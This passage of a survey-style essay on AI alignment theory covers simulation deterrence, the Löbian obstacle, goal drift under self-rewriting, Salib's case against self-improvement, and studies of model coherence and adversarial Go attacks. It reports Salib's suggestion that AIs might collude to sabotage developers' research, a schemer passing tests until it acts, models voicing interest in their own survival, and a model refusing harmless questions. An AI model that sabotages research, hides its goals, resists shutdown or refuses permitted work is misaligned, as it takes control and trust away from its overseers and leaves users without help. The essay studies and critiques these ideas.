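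Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had already argued against simpler versions of this idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022). He says an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run. It could check by looking for things that are very hard to fake, such as a whole stock market's reaction to superintelligent trading. He also sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to people rather than, for example, filling the universe with corkscrews. Threatening to punish the AI's copies would not work either, because an agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them.

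Matolcsi accepts much of this but thinks it doesn't address his version, in which the simulators are far more advanced than we are and offer a reward rather than make a threat. Replying in the comments, Soares set aside the question of trickery and asked whether the survivors would have enough resources to offer. He pictured reality as many branches, with humanity surviving in some and dying in others. The survivors would have a huge number of doomed populations to rescue, and others might compete for the same AI's cooperation. If survival depended on 75 coin flips all landing the right way, the surviving branches would have about one 38-billion-trillionth of the total weight. They could offer everything they had and still struggle to secure a single star for the doomed populations.

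Matolcsi found odds that low hard to believe. If they were right, he said, Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria than by working on AI safety. Soares answered that the odds depend on when you start counting. Fifty years ago, he said, 75 lucky coincidences would very likely have been enough to save humanity. His best guess was that they would not be enough today, though he had not thought about it in detail.

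Other commenters objected that an AI that won could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that ruthlessness works, and that surviving humans might feel no obligation to keep a promise their ancestors made while frightened. Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI might ignore the argument, or kill a great many people while taking over, and he does not think the proposal is a sure defence. But he considers it a pretty strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80 percent. That conclusion depends on how an unknown mind would weigh an unsettled question, so it is a reason to be slightly less confident of extinction, but not one to rely on in planning.

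### An AI that does not think about aliens

To prevent the problem from arising, Yudkowsky suggests in *Modeling distant superintelligences* that the first advanced AI should be one that "does not think about aliens, period", unless it is meant to run the world by itself. He knows of no task for a more limited AI that requires such thoughts. They also carry other risks. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail has in effect built one inside itself, which might get out or blackmail the AI into changing its goals. A detailed model of an alien civilisation could also contain beings capable of suffering.

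It would be hard to build an AI like this. A curious system that asked why we see no signs of alien life would soon think about alien superintelligences, and a very capable system would often have reason to ask. Its makers would have to block one line of thought without damaging the reasoning around it. Christiano thought it futile to try to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that people can already imagine. He also worried that researchers would dismiss AI safety as crazy if its advocates raised ideas like this one without much stronger arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that this danger would not be high on his list to explain to sceptics, but still thought it could ruin a system whose designers ignored it.

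Yudkowsky's advice also conflicts with Matolcsi's proposal, because an AI that never thinks about simulators cannot hope for a reward from them. People who followed the advice and still got the AI's goals wrong would have given up whatever protection the simulations offered.

A second safeguard from Arbital is to make the AI's behaviour depend partly on a signal that people control directly, such as a switch. A distant mind can influence what the AI believes about the cause of a signal, but it cannot stop people from pressing the switch. However, the more an AI's goal depends on such a signal, the greater the risk of wireheading.

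## Can a system rewrite itself many times and keep its goals?

A machine could also lose its goals while improving itself, with no distant mind involved. The usual view is that it would take great care not to, since under Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis it has a reason to resist any change to its goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, trace the argument to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who concluded that a rational machine should never turn itself into one with a different goal. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that a property *tiles* if a machine with that property has no motive to change it, so the property repeats from version to version like tiles on a floor.

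Besides a motive to keep its goal, the machine needs a way to tell which successors would keep it. This is hard because a successor is useful mainly for thinking of things its maker can't, so the machine can't expect to predict its successor's every decision. It has to rely on some general reason to trust those decisions.

### What a machine cannot prove about itself

A mathematical proof would be the most reassuring reason to believe that a system will keep its goals as it rewrites itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may take a certain action only after verifying some sentence A. The machine reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now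 knows that S proves A, but it still can't act, because to conclude that A is true it also needs the statement "if S proves A, then A". Without that statement, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that S can prove this further statement only if it can already prove A. With ⊢ for "S proves" and □A for "A has a proof in S", Löb's theorem is

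if ⊢ (□A → A), then ⊢ A

so, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself only when it already knows the answer. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if S proves L, then A".

1. Suppose S proves L. S can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it has proved L. Together these give A, so S proves A.
2. S can follow that reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves A".
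3. Adding the assumed self-trust, "if S proves A, then A", gives "if S proves L, then A".
4. But that is L. So S has proved L, can confirm that it has, and A follows.

If A is "0 = 1", the theorem yields Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that this is a serious problem for a machine that builds successors. The assistant had a finished proof to hand over, but a successor will find its proofs later, so its maker has to know in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true. In general, the maker can prove this only about a proof system weaker than its own.

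Let S0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let S1 be S0 plus axioms stating that whatever S0 proves is true. S2 adds the same about S1, and so on. A machine that uses S100 can approve a successor that uses S99, which can approve one that uses S98. After a hundred rewrites only ordinary arithmetic is left, and the next successor has to use a weaker system. Each machine may be faster than its maker, but it can prove less, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

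One easy repair is to let the machine treat "S proves A" as being as good as A. Weaver accepts that this deals with the assistant's report, but it fails for conditions that cover infinitely many cases. The machine may prove that S can prove A(n) for each number n, and still be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver's own solution is to call a sentence "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Letting the machine act on whatever is assertible solves the problem, but its makers are then in effect supplying trust that the machine could not justify by proof.

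Other repairs change the logic or what the program has to prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes reasoners that do not always know whether they know something, so Löb's theorem can't be derived for them. *Working through a small tiling result* has the program prove that safety proofs will exist when it needs them, instead of proving safety directly, but warns that the method is brittle.

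### Trust without certainty

Much of the later work gives up proof for probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, under which a language like that of arithmetic cannot define its own truth. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a group that Yudkowsky co-founded.) Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities and satisfy

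if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

The system can access its own probabilities to any degree of precision but never exactly, and that small imprecision is enough to block the paradoxes. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proves that such probabilities exist but doesn't give a way to compute them. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the system can't give any positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and that a version of this principle, stated in its own logic, also holds.

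Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that can be computed, if very slowly, in *Logical Induction* (2016). It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical sentences, and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can exploit them without limit. Over time it comes to trust its future self in roughly this sense:

P now(A, given that P later(A) > p) is at least about p

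*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why "roughly" is needed. Let A be the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below p". If the reasoner learns that it will later give A a probability above p, it can see that A is false, so it should not defer to that later probability. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the reasoner only approximate information about its later beliefs.

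The reasoner also learns to believe patterns before it can prove them. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones. This is probably the most natural way to trust a smarter successor, but a successor with a good track record may still behave differently once the stakes change. The reasoner also uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose actions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they offer little help to a machine that has to get its first few rewrites right.

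Demski and colleagues analyze choices directly, starting from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For any plan that includes a rewrite, there is another in which the machine behaves in exactly the same way without rewriting itself. If the world responds only to what the machine does, not how it thinks, the two plans are worth the same, so the rewrite gains nothing. This argument works for a machine that picks its whole plan at once. For one that decides step by step, the proof needs the added assumption that its separate decisions fit together well, and Demski and colleagues call the resulting self-confidence "bold and unjustifiable". Real machines would rewrite themselves mostly to think faster or better, which the model leaves out because its machine can already carry out any plan. Even so, one researcher in the field, commenting on *seeking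 collaborators*, has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results look strong enough.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard doubts that proof was ever the right standard. He argues that a machine's proofs about its surroundings rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculation. Engineers replace the software in aircraft and power stations without proving that their own reasoning is sound. AI research has also moved away from proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" was designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code and use test scores instead of proofs to judge the changes. They found that an agent's score on coding tests does not match its potential for further self-improvement.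 The tests could easily miss a change in goals too, because they were never meant to measure goals.

The Löbian obstacle limits a machine that requires proof before it rewrites itself, but I would not expect it to stop one that accepts good evidence instead. However, relying on evidence becomes riskier with repetition. If the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, so a million proofs in a row are as safe as one. But if the machine relies on tests that occasionally miss a fault, the chance that a fault gets through grows with each use.

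### Small faults and many rewrites

Turchin and Denkenberger describe several ways for a rewrite to go wrong. Each new version of the code may bring new bugs, which are harder to find in a more complex system. The first programmers may have left "sleeping" bugs that appear only at a very late stage. (Programs that stored the year as two digits worked for decades before the year 2000 made them a problem.) The machine may also have to restart before a change takes effect, and it could lose control of its surroundings during the restart. A machine with rivals would probably accept riskier rewrites to keep up. However, Turchin and Denkenberger allow that a superhuman AI might design a good "safe mode" for recovering from most bugs.

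Some arithmetic shows how much repetition matters. Suppose every rewrite has a 0.1 percent chance of damaging the machine's goals without anyone noticing, the machine included. If the risks are independent and nothing repairs the damage later, the chance that the goals are intact after n rewrites is

0.999^n

which is 90 percent after 100 rewrites, 37 percent after 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. For a 99 percent chance of getting through a million rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

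But the risk may fall as the machine gets better at checking its work. If p₁ is the risk at the first rewrite, p₂ the risk at the second and so on, the chance of lasting for ever is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as no single rewrite is certain to do damage, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

| Risk at the k-th rewrite | Intact after 1,000 | Intact after 1,000,000 | Intact for ever |
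|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every time | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% ÷ k | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.1% ÷ k² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the middle row, the machine is bound to fail eventually, but its chance of being intact does not drop to half until about 10^301 rewrites. No machine would need that many, because physical limits on computation cap how much it can improve, and a machine close to those limits could stop rewriting itself. In practice, whether the risk falls and how soon matter much more than whether the sum is finite.

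Nobody knows how likely each rewrite is to corrupt the system's goals, and this uncertainty raises the odds that the goals survive. Suppose the risk per rewrite is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or practically nothing. The chance that the goals are intact after 1,000 rewrites is then 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if the risk were known to be the average, 0.1 percent. It never falls much below 50 percent, however many rewrites follow. A forecast for a long series of rewrites depends mainly on how likely it is that the machine's checks are extremely good. The risk could also rise over time if a rewrite damages the checks themselves, because each later version would then pass on more faults than the one before.

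Tětek and colleagues found a way for goals to drift even when every rewrite does exactly what the machine intends. They return to the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues had proved safe, and drop the assumption that it always makes the best choice. Their agent may fall short of the best available choice by up to a small amount ε. As before, it earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by a factor γ. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step t is

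ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to the most it could ever earn, 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss starts at 0.01 and reaches the maximum of 100 after about 917 more steps. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10 and the agent can lose all of it within 66.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. At γ = 0.99, it counts a loss 917 steps away at about a ten-thousandth of its size, so a rewrite that ruins everything from then on counts as an error of only 0.01 today. Small errors in the agent's beliefs, utility function or discount factor don't grow in this way. An agent with such errors can lose no more than a similar agent that cannot rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues stress that their result is a worst case and that many such agents would do better. Their model also leaves out people who could step in and correct the agent.

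### Would it rather stay as it is?

A machine that understood these risks might decide against improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI considering an upgrade faces the same alignment problem as people do. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The steel AI begins to take apart the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to switch it off, it destroys the maker.

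Giving the successor the same goal may not help. Developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself, so it may end up with a goal like "paperclips that I make". A successor with a copy of that goal would want to make the paperclips itself, so the two would compete. An AI may also have learned to value something other than what its developers rewarded. Salib cites an AI that was rewarded for opening chests with keys. In training, there were always more chests than keys. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including those it had no use for. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips by bending metal might come to value the bending. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover casting and come to value that instead, which the first AI would regard as a disaster. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal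 into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters and nobody knows how to read it.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor. He expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off near human level, "at least if AIs have their way", giving people time to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs would have no reason to pause, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

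I find the argument persuasive as a reason for an AI to be cautious, but much less so as a forecast of what it will do, because an AI may well accept some risk to its goals. Suppose an upgrade doubles what it can achieve but has a 10 percent chance of replacing its goal, an outcome it values at zero. The upgrade is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much as staying the same, so a machine that maximises expected utility takes it. If it gets the same offer ten times, it accepts every time and has a 35 percent chance of still having its goal. After fifty upgrades, the chance is about half a percent, even though each choice was right by the machine's own standard. A machine with a bounded utility function would stop at some point, as would someone following the timid theories in the earlier paradox.

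An AI that expects people to replace it soon might also accept an upgrade that will probably change its goals, because the upgrade could still be its best chance of achieving its current goals. Salib notes that companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that cares only about its current task has no reason to mind what goals its successor has.

Salib accepts several limits to his argument. An AI could run the same program on faster hardware at fairly low risk, though building the hardware would be slow and people might notice. People may also push AI past human level without its consent. He suggests that AIs could work together to prevent this, perhaps by showing each other their code, and then sabotage research with corrupted data and hidden bugs. He presents this as something that might save people from themselves. But an AI that sabotages its developers'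 research is already outside their control, and it would also have reason to sabotage research on controlling AI.

### Self-improving AI today

Progress has not levelled off since Salib wrote. This is weak evidence about what an AI would choose, because companies still decide whether to train the next model, and current systems mostly help when asked.

The coding agents that Wang and colleagues study come closer to rewriting themselves. In this kind of research, an agent repeatedly edits its own code, producing a tree of versions. The search then favours the branches whose versions score best on software engineering tests.

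Researchers still set up the search and choose the tests, and they can notice a fault that the agent misses. As their share of the work shrinks, the chance of undetected damage will depend more on how well AI systems check AI work.

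## Do AI systems become more reliable as they become more capable?

AI systems can check each other's work only if they are reliable, and people often assume that reliability comes with intelligence. Many of the failures described so far depend on a similar assumption, because a machine that covers the universe with smiles, or guards its reward for a million years, has to pursue one goal consistently for a very long time. If greater intelligence made machines less consistent, those failures would be less likely, but erratic behaviour would become a bigger problem.

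### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called behaviour coherent if a single fixed set of goals explains it well. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, but he called them a "hot mess" because they change their goals and undermine their own plans. He expected intelligent machines to behave this way too, because complex systems are harder to hold to a single goal than simple ones.

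He tested the idea by surveying 14 volunteers, all of whom had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. The entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike.

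This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence in different ways. A crow may also seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons. And the trend could reverse at higher intelligence, if a mind became able to notice and remove its own inconsistencies.

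A smarter system could still be more effective even if it is less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of it that the system uses coherently. If total ability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 80 to 40 percent, effective ability rises from 8 to 40.

### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that looked for the effect in the mistakes of real AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, start from a standard formula in statistics:

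error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 is off by 2 on average, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Both have an error of 4, but only the first is wrong in a consistent way. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between attempts:

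error-incoherence = variance ÷ total error

It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on KL divergence.

The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about the models' attitudes to things like being disconnected. In most tests, each model attempted each question at least 30 times. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

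The clearest result was that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that comparison. A long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model does the reasoning. If so, the result is partly due to the questions. This is a good reason to doubt that longer thinking *causes* the inconsistency, but the pattern itself remains.

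Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were slightly less consistent, though the data were noisy. In the imitation task, larger models learned the target's location faster than they learned to move towards it steadily, so inconsistency made up a growing share of their error.

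Averaging E independent answers divides the variance part of the error by E but leaves the bias unchanged, which the team confirmed with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging is often impossible for a system that acts in the world, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone by making more attempts.

In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say the results are some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

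### A ratio that can rise while everything improves

The main objection is that error-incoherence is a share, so it can go up while a model gets better in every respect. Here is an invented example, with the effect of averaging in the last row:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |
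| Stronger, averaging ten answers | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 23% |

The stronger model makes a fifth of the error, and both parts have shrunk, but its error-incoherence has tripled.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM takes this further. He argues that a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, and asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against their interests. He also points out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions.

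Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model like that would put people in a much better position, because when it pursued a wrong goal, it would not do so consistently from one copy or one moment to the next. He said the measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. He apologised for parts of the original blog post, which he called sloppy. In another reply, the team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of the writing had overstated what it meant for superintelligence.

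In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reported a more technical problem with the study's measure of error-incoherence in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They ran made-up answers to three-option questions through the study's own code. A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, 1.0. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, and one that picks each option equally often scores 0.94. The measure therefore rates a mostly correct model as less coherent than random guessing.

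This happens because the code in effect measures bias from the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is zero and every wrong answer counts as variance. Better models' most common answers are right on more questions, so their scores rise towards 1 even if they contradict themselves less often. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same data, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three open families, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions.

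They also ran their own test with 175 clear-cut questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code did far worse, and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. The test is designed to catch only glaring contradictions, so a good score does not prove that a model is coherent.

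On this evidence, larger models probably contradict themselves less than smaller ones on the same questions, which goes against the hot mess hypothesis. The finding about longer tasks has held up better, though it relies on the same ratio.

### What the tasks could not reveal

RobertM also objects that the study "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers, meaning systems preparing a treacherous turn. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees. He thinks a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want.

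That is true once the schemer acts on its goal. But during a test, it would answer the science questions correctly and repair the software as asked, just as Yudkowsky's con man hands over five-dollar bills. Correct answers add nothing to bias or variance, so its scores on these tasks would look like those of any other good model.

Hägele and colleagues also describe another limit to their result. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect the first gap and the variance to approach zero as models become more capable. The second gap has no reason to shrink, since better training only brings the model closer to what was rewarded. They worry that consistent failure would dominate if the training target were badly chosen, as with the smile-counting machine. They believe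 the tasks in their study had no significant flaw of this kind, so the "industrial accident" picture applies mainly to systems whose training rewarded what people wanted.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers a test because the best Go programs are far better than people at this one task. KataGo, a free superhuman program, came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have trained with it since. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that learned to beat KataGo by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of it. The opponent won 97 percent of its games against one version of KataGo, but it plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

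Its main strategy is the "cyclic attack", in which it gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo misjudges whether such a group is safe. People can learn to use the attack, and they can easily teach a novice to defend against it. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's release.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences:

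- KataGo's developer added positions from the cyclic attack to its practice games, beginning in December 2022.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that attacker.
- They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was to blame.

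The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. None of the three held up against an opponent trained specifically to beat the defended program:

| Defended program | Search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
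| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

(The rows show five different opponents. KataGo needs only about 64 search steps per move to play at a superhuman level.)

Attacking also took relatively little computing power. The opponent in the first row used about 6 percent as much as KataGo's own training, and the opponent in the third row used less than 5 percent. The first opponent won with a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

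The defences did help. When the program in the third row searched 4,096 steps per move instead of 512, the same opponent's win rate dropped to 4 percent. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to stop known attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them, so they think that practice against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

KataGo's weakness is closer to what the hot mess study calls bias than to variance, because the same situation fools it repeatedly. Having ten copies of KataGo vote would therefore not help much. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the fault arises because these programs learn by playing against themselves. An opponent with the same blind spot never punishes the mistake. Similarly, when AI systems check each other's work, a checker that learned in the same way as the system it checks may miss the same faults.

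### The same easy question, sixteen times

General-purpose models, unlike Go programs, sometimes fail at easy tasks even when no one is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced an exam of 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, have published only 112 of the questions so that models cannot learn the others in training. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or colours. The researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong while they were writing the exam.

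The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their chance of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each (16 right answers in a row) averaged 86 percent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
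| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some fall is inevitable, because a small chance of error adds up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8 percent chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 70 percent of the time. It does much better because its errors cluster on a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

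Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version, while the other three versions produced few mistakes. A second model from another company may therefore be a less independent check than it seems.

About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort cut its sixteen-in-a-row score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

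Overall, the exam results support the view that reliability rises with capability. More powerful models generally scored higher on the strict standard, and newer models usually beat their predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored 92.4 percent, up from 83.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored lower than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus sometimes refused to answer harmless questions.

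The models compare better with people than the exam's name suggests. Individuals working with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three people in four could solve. Nobody tested whether the same person would be right sixteen times in a row. But different kinds of question are hard for people and for models. People made most of their mistakes on logic and rule-following, and fewest on pictures. Someone who judges an AI by what a person of similar ability could do will therefore be wrong about where it fails.

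### When more thinking or a bigger model makes things worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow or think for longer, which researchers call *inverse scaling*. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which extra reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest one, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it hardly reasoned, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 was right 70 percent of the time in its shortest attempts and 30 percent in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

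The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. They reached the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use every piece of information in the question. In another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to drop a sensible first guess in favour of a factor that hardly mattered. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

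The researchers had to design special tasks to find these effects, and ordinary arithmetic tests showed no such drop. The models are also more than a year old. The results show that more thinking can make an answer worse, but they give little evidence of how often that happens in normal use.

Larger models can also do worse than small ones on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that small models beat large ones on between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of the problems in standard tests, by 28 percentage points on average. That average overstates the gap because it covers only problems where small models won, and some of those wins were luck.

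*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) also finds smaller models beating larger ones among open models that read images, mostly on tasks that involve visual perception, certain scientific subjects or comparing several pictures. The researchers took 375 of these cases and had both models reason step by step. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, about a quarter, and the larger one moved ahead in 101. Much of the effect therefore disappears when both models reason before answering.

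### Rarer mistakes with more at stake

People give more capable systems longer and more important tasks, so a system's mistakes could become rarer and still do more damage in total. Suppose a system fails at one task in 100 and each failure costs $1,000, for an expected loss of $10 per task. Its successor fails at only one task in 10,000, but people trust it with work where a failure costs $1 million, so the expected loss rises to $100 per task.

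Longer tasks have a similar effect, because small risks add up over many steps as they do over many rewrites. A system that makes errors a tenth as often as its predecessor is still less likely to finish a task a hundred times longer than its predecessor was to finish the shorter one.

Rare failures are harder to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, its makers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. People may also stop checking work that is nearly always right.

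This argument has limits. The point about long tasks assumes that nobody corrects a mistake, but a capable system can often notice its own mistake and go back. People can also withhold the most dangerous jobs until a system has shown it is reliable, as they do with pilots and surgeons. And companies have a strong motive to make systems dependable over long tasks, because customers pay for that. One commenter on RobertM's critique doubts that capable systems would become less coherent while the whole industry is competing to keep them coherent for longer.

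So far, AI systems seem to be becoming consistent more slowly than they are becoming capable. Kelly and colleagues cite research on AI agents in which consistency between runs improved more slowly than average accuracy. People who judge a system by its average accuracy will probably trust it with too much. This makes damaging accidents likely, but people would survive and learn from most of them. A mistake could kill everyone only if the system controlled something that everyone depends on.

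### From present models to a superintelligence

Sohl-Dickstein thinks measurements like these are among the best available guides to superintelligence. Modern AI grew out of the discovery that simple trends in small models often continue in much larger ones, and he expects trends in the *types* of error to be more informative than thought experiments. RobertM thinks this extrapolates too far, both from tiny models to a superintelligence and from a trend in test scores to what goes on inside such a system.

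Both have a point. A trend is more believable when researchers keep measuring the same thing as systems grow, and the error rate on a fixed set of questions meets that condition fairly well. But no multiple-choice test measures whether a system has a lasting goal of its own. Error-incoherence is a poor basis for prediction in any case, because the way researchers calculate it can create the trend.

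The Go results probably carry over best to superintelligence, because KataGo has been far above human level for years and still has weaknesses that a beginner could learn to avoid. They show that a superhuman system may not have found and fixed its own flaws, at least if it learns as KataGo did. But KataGo cannot reason about how it was trained or search for its blind spots. A superintelligence could, and might remove many of them, though nobody can check this with present models.

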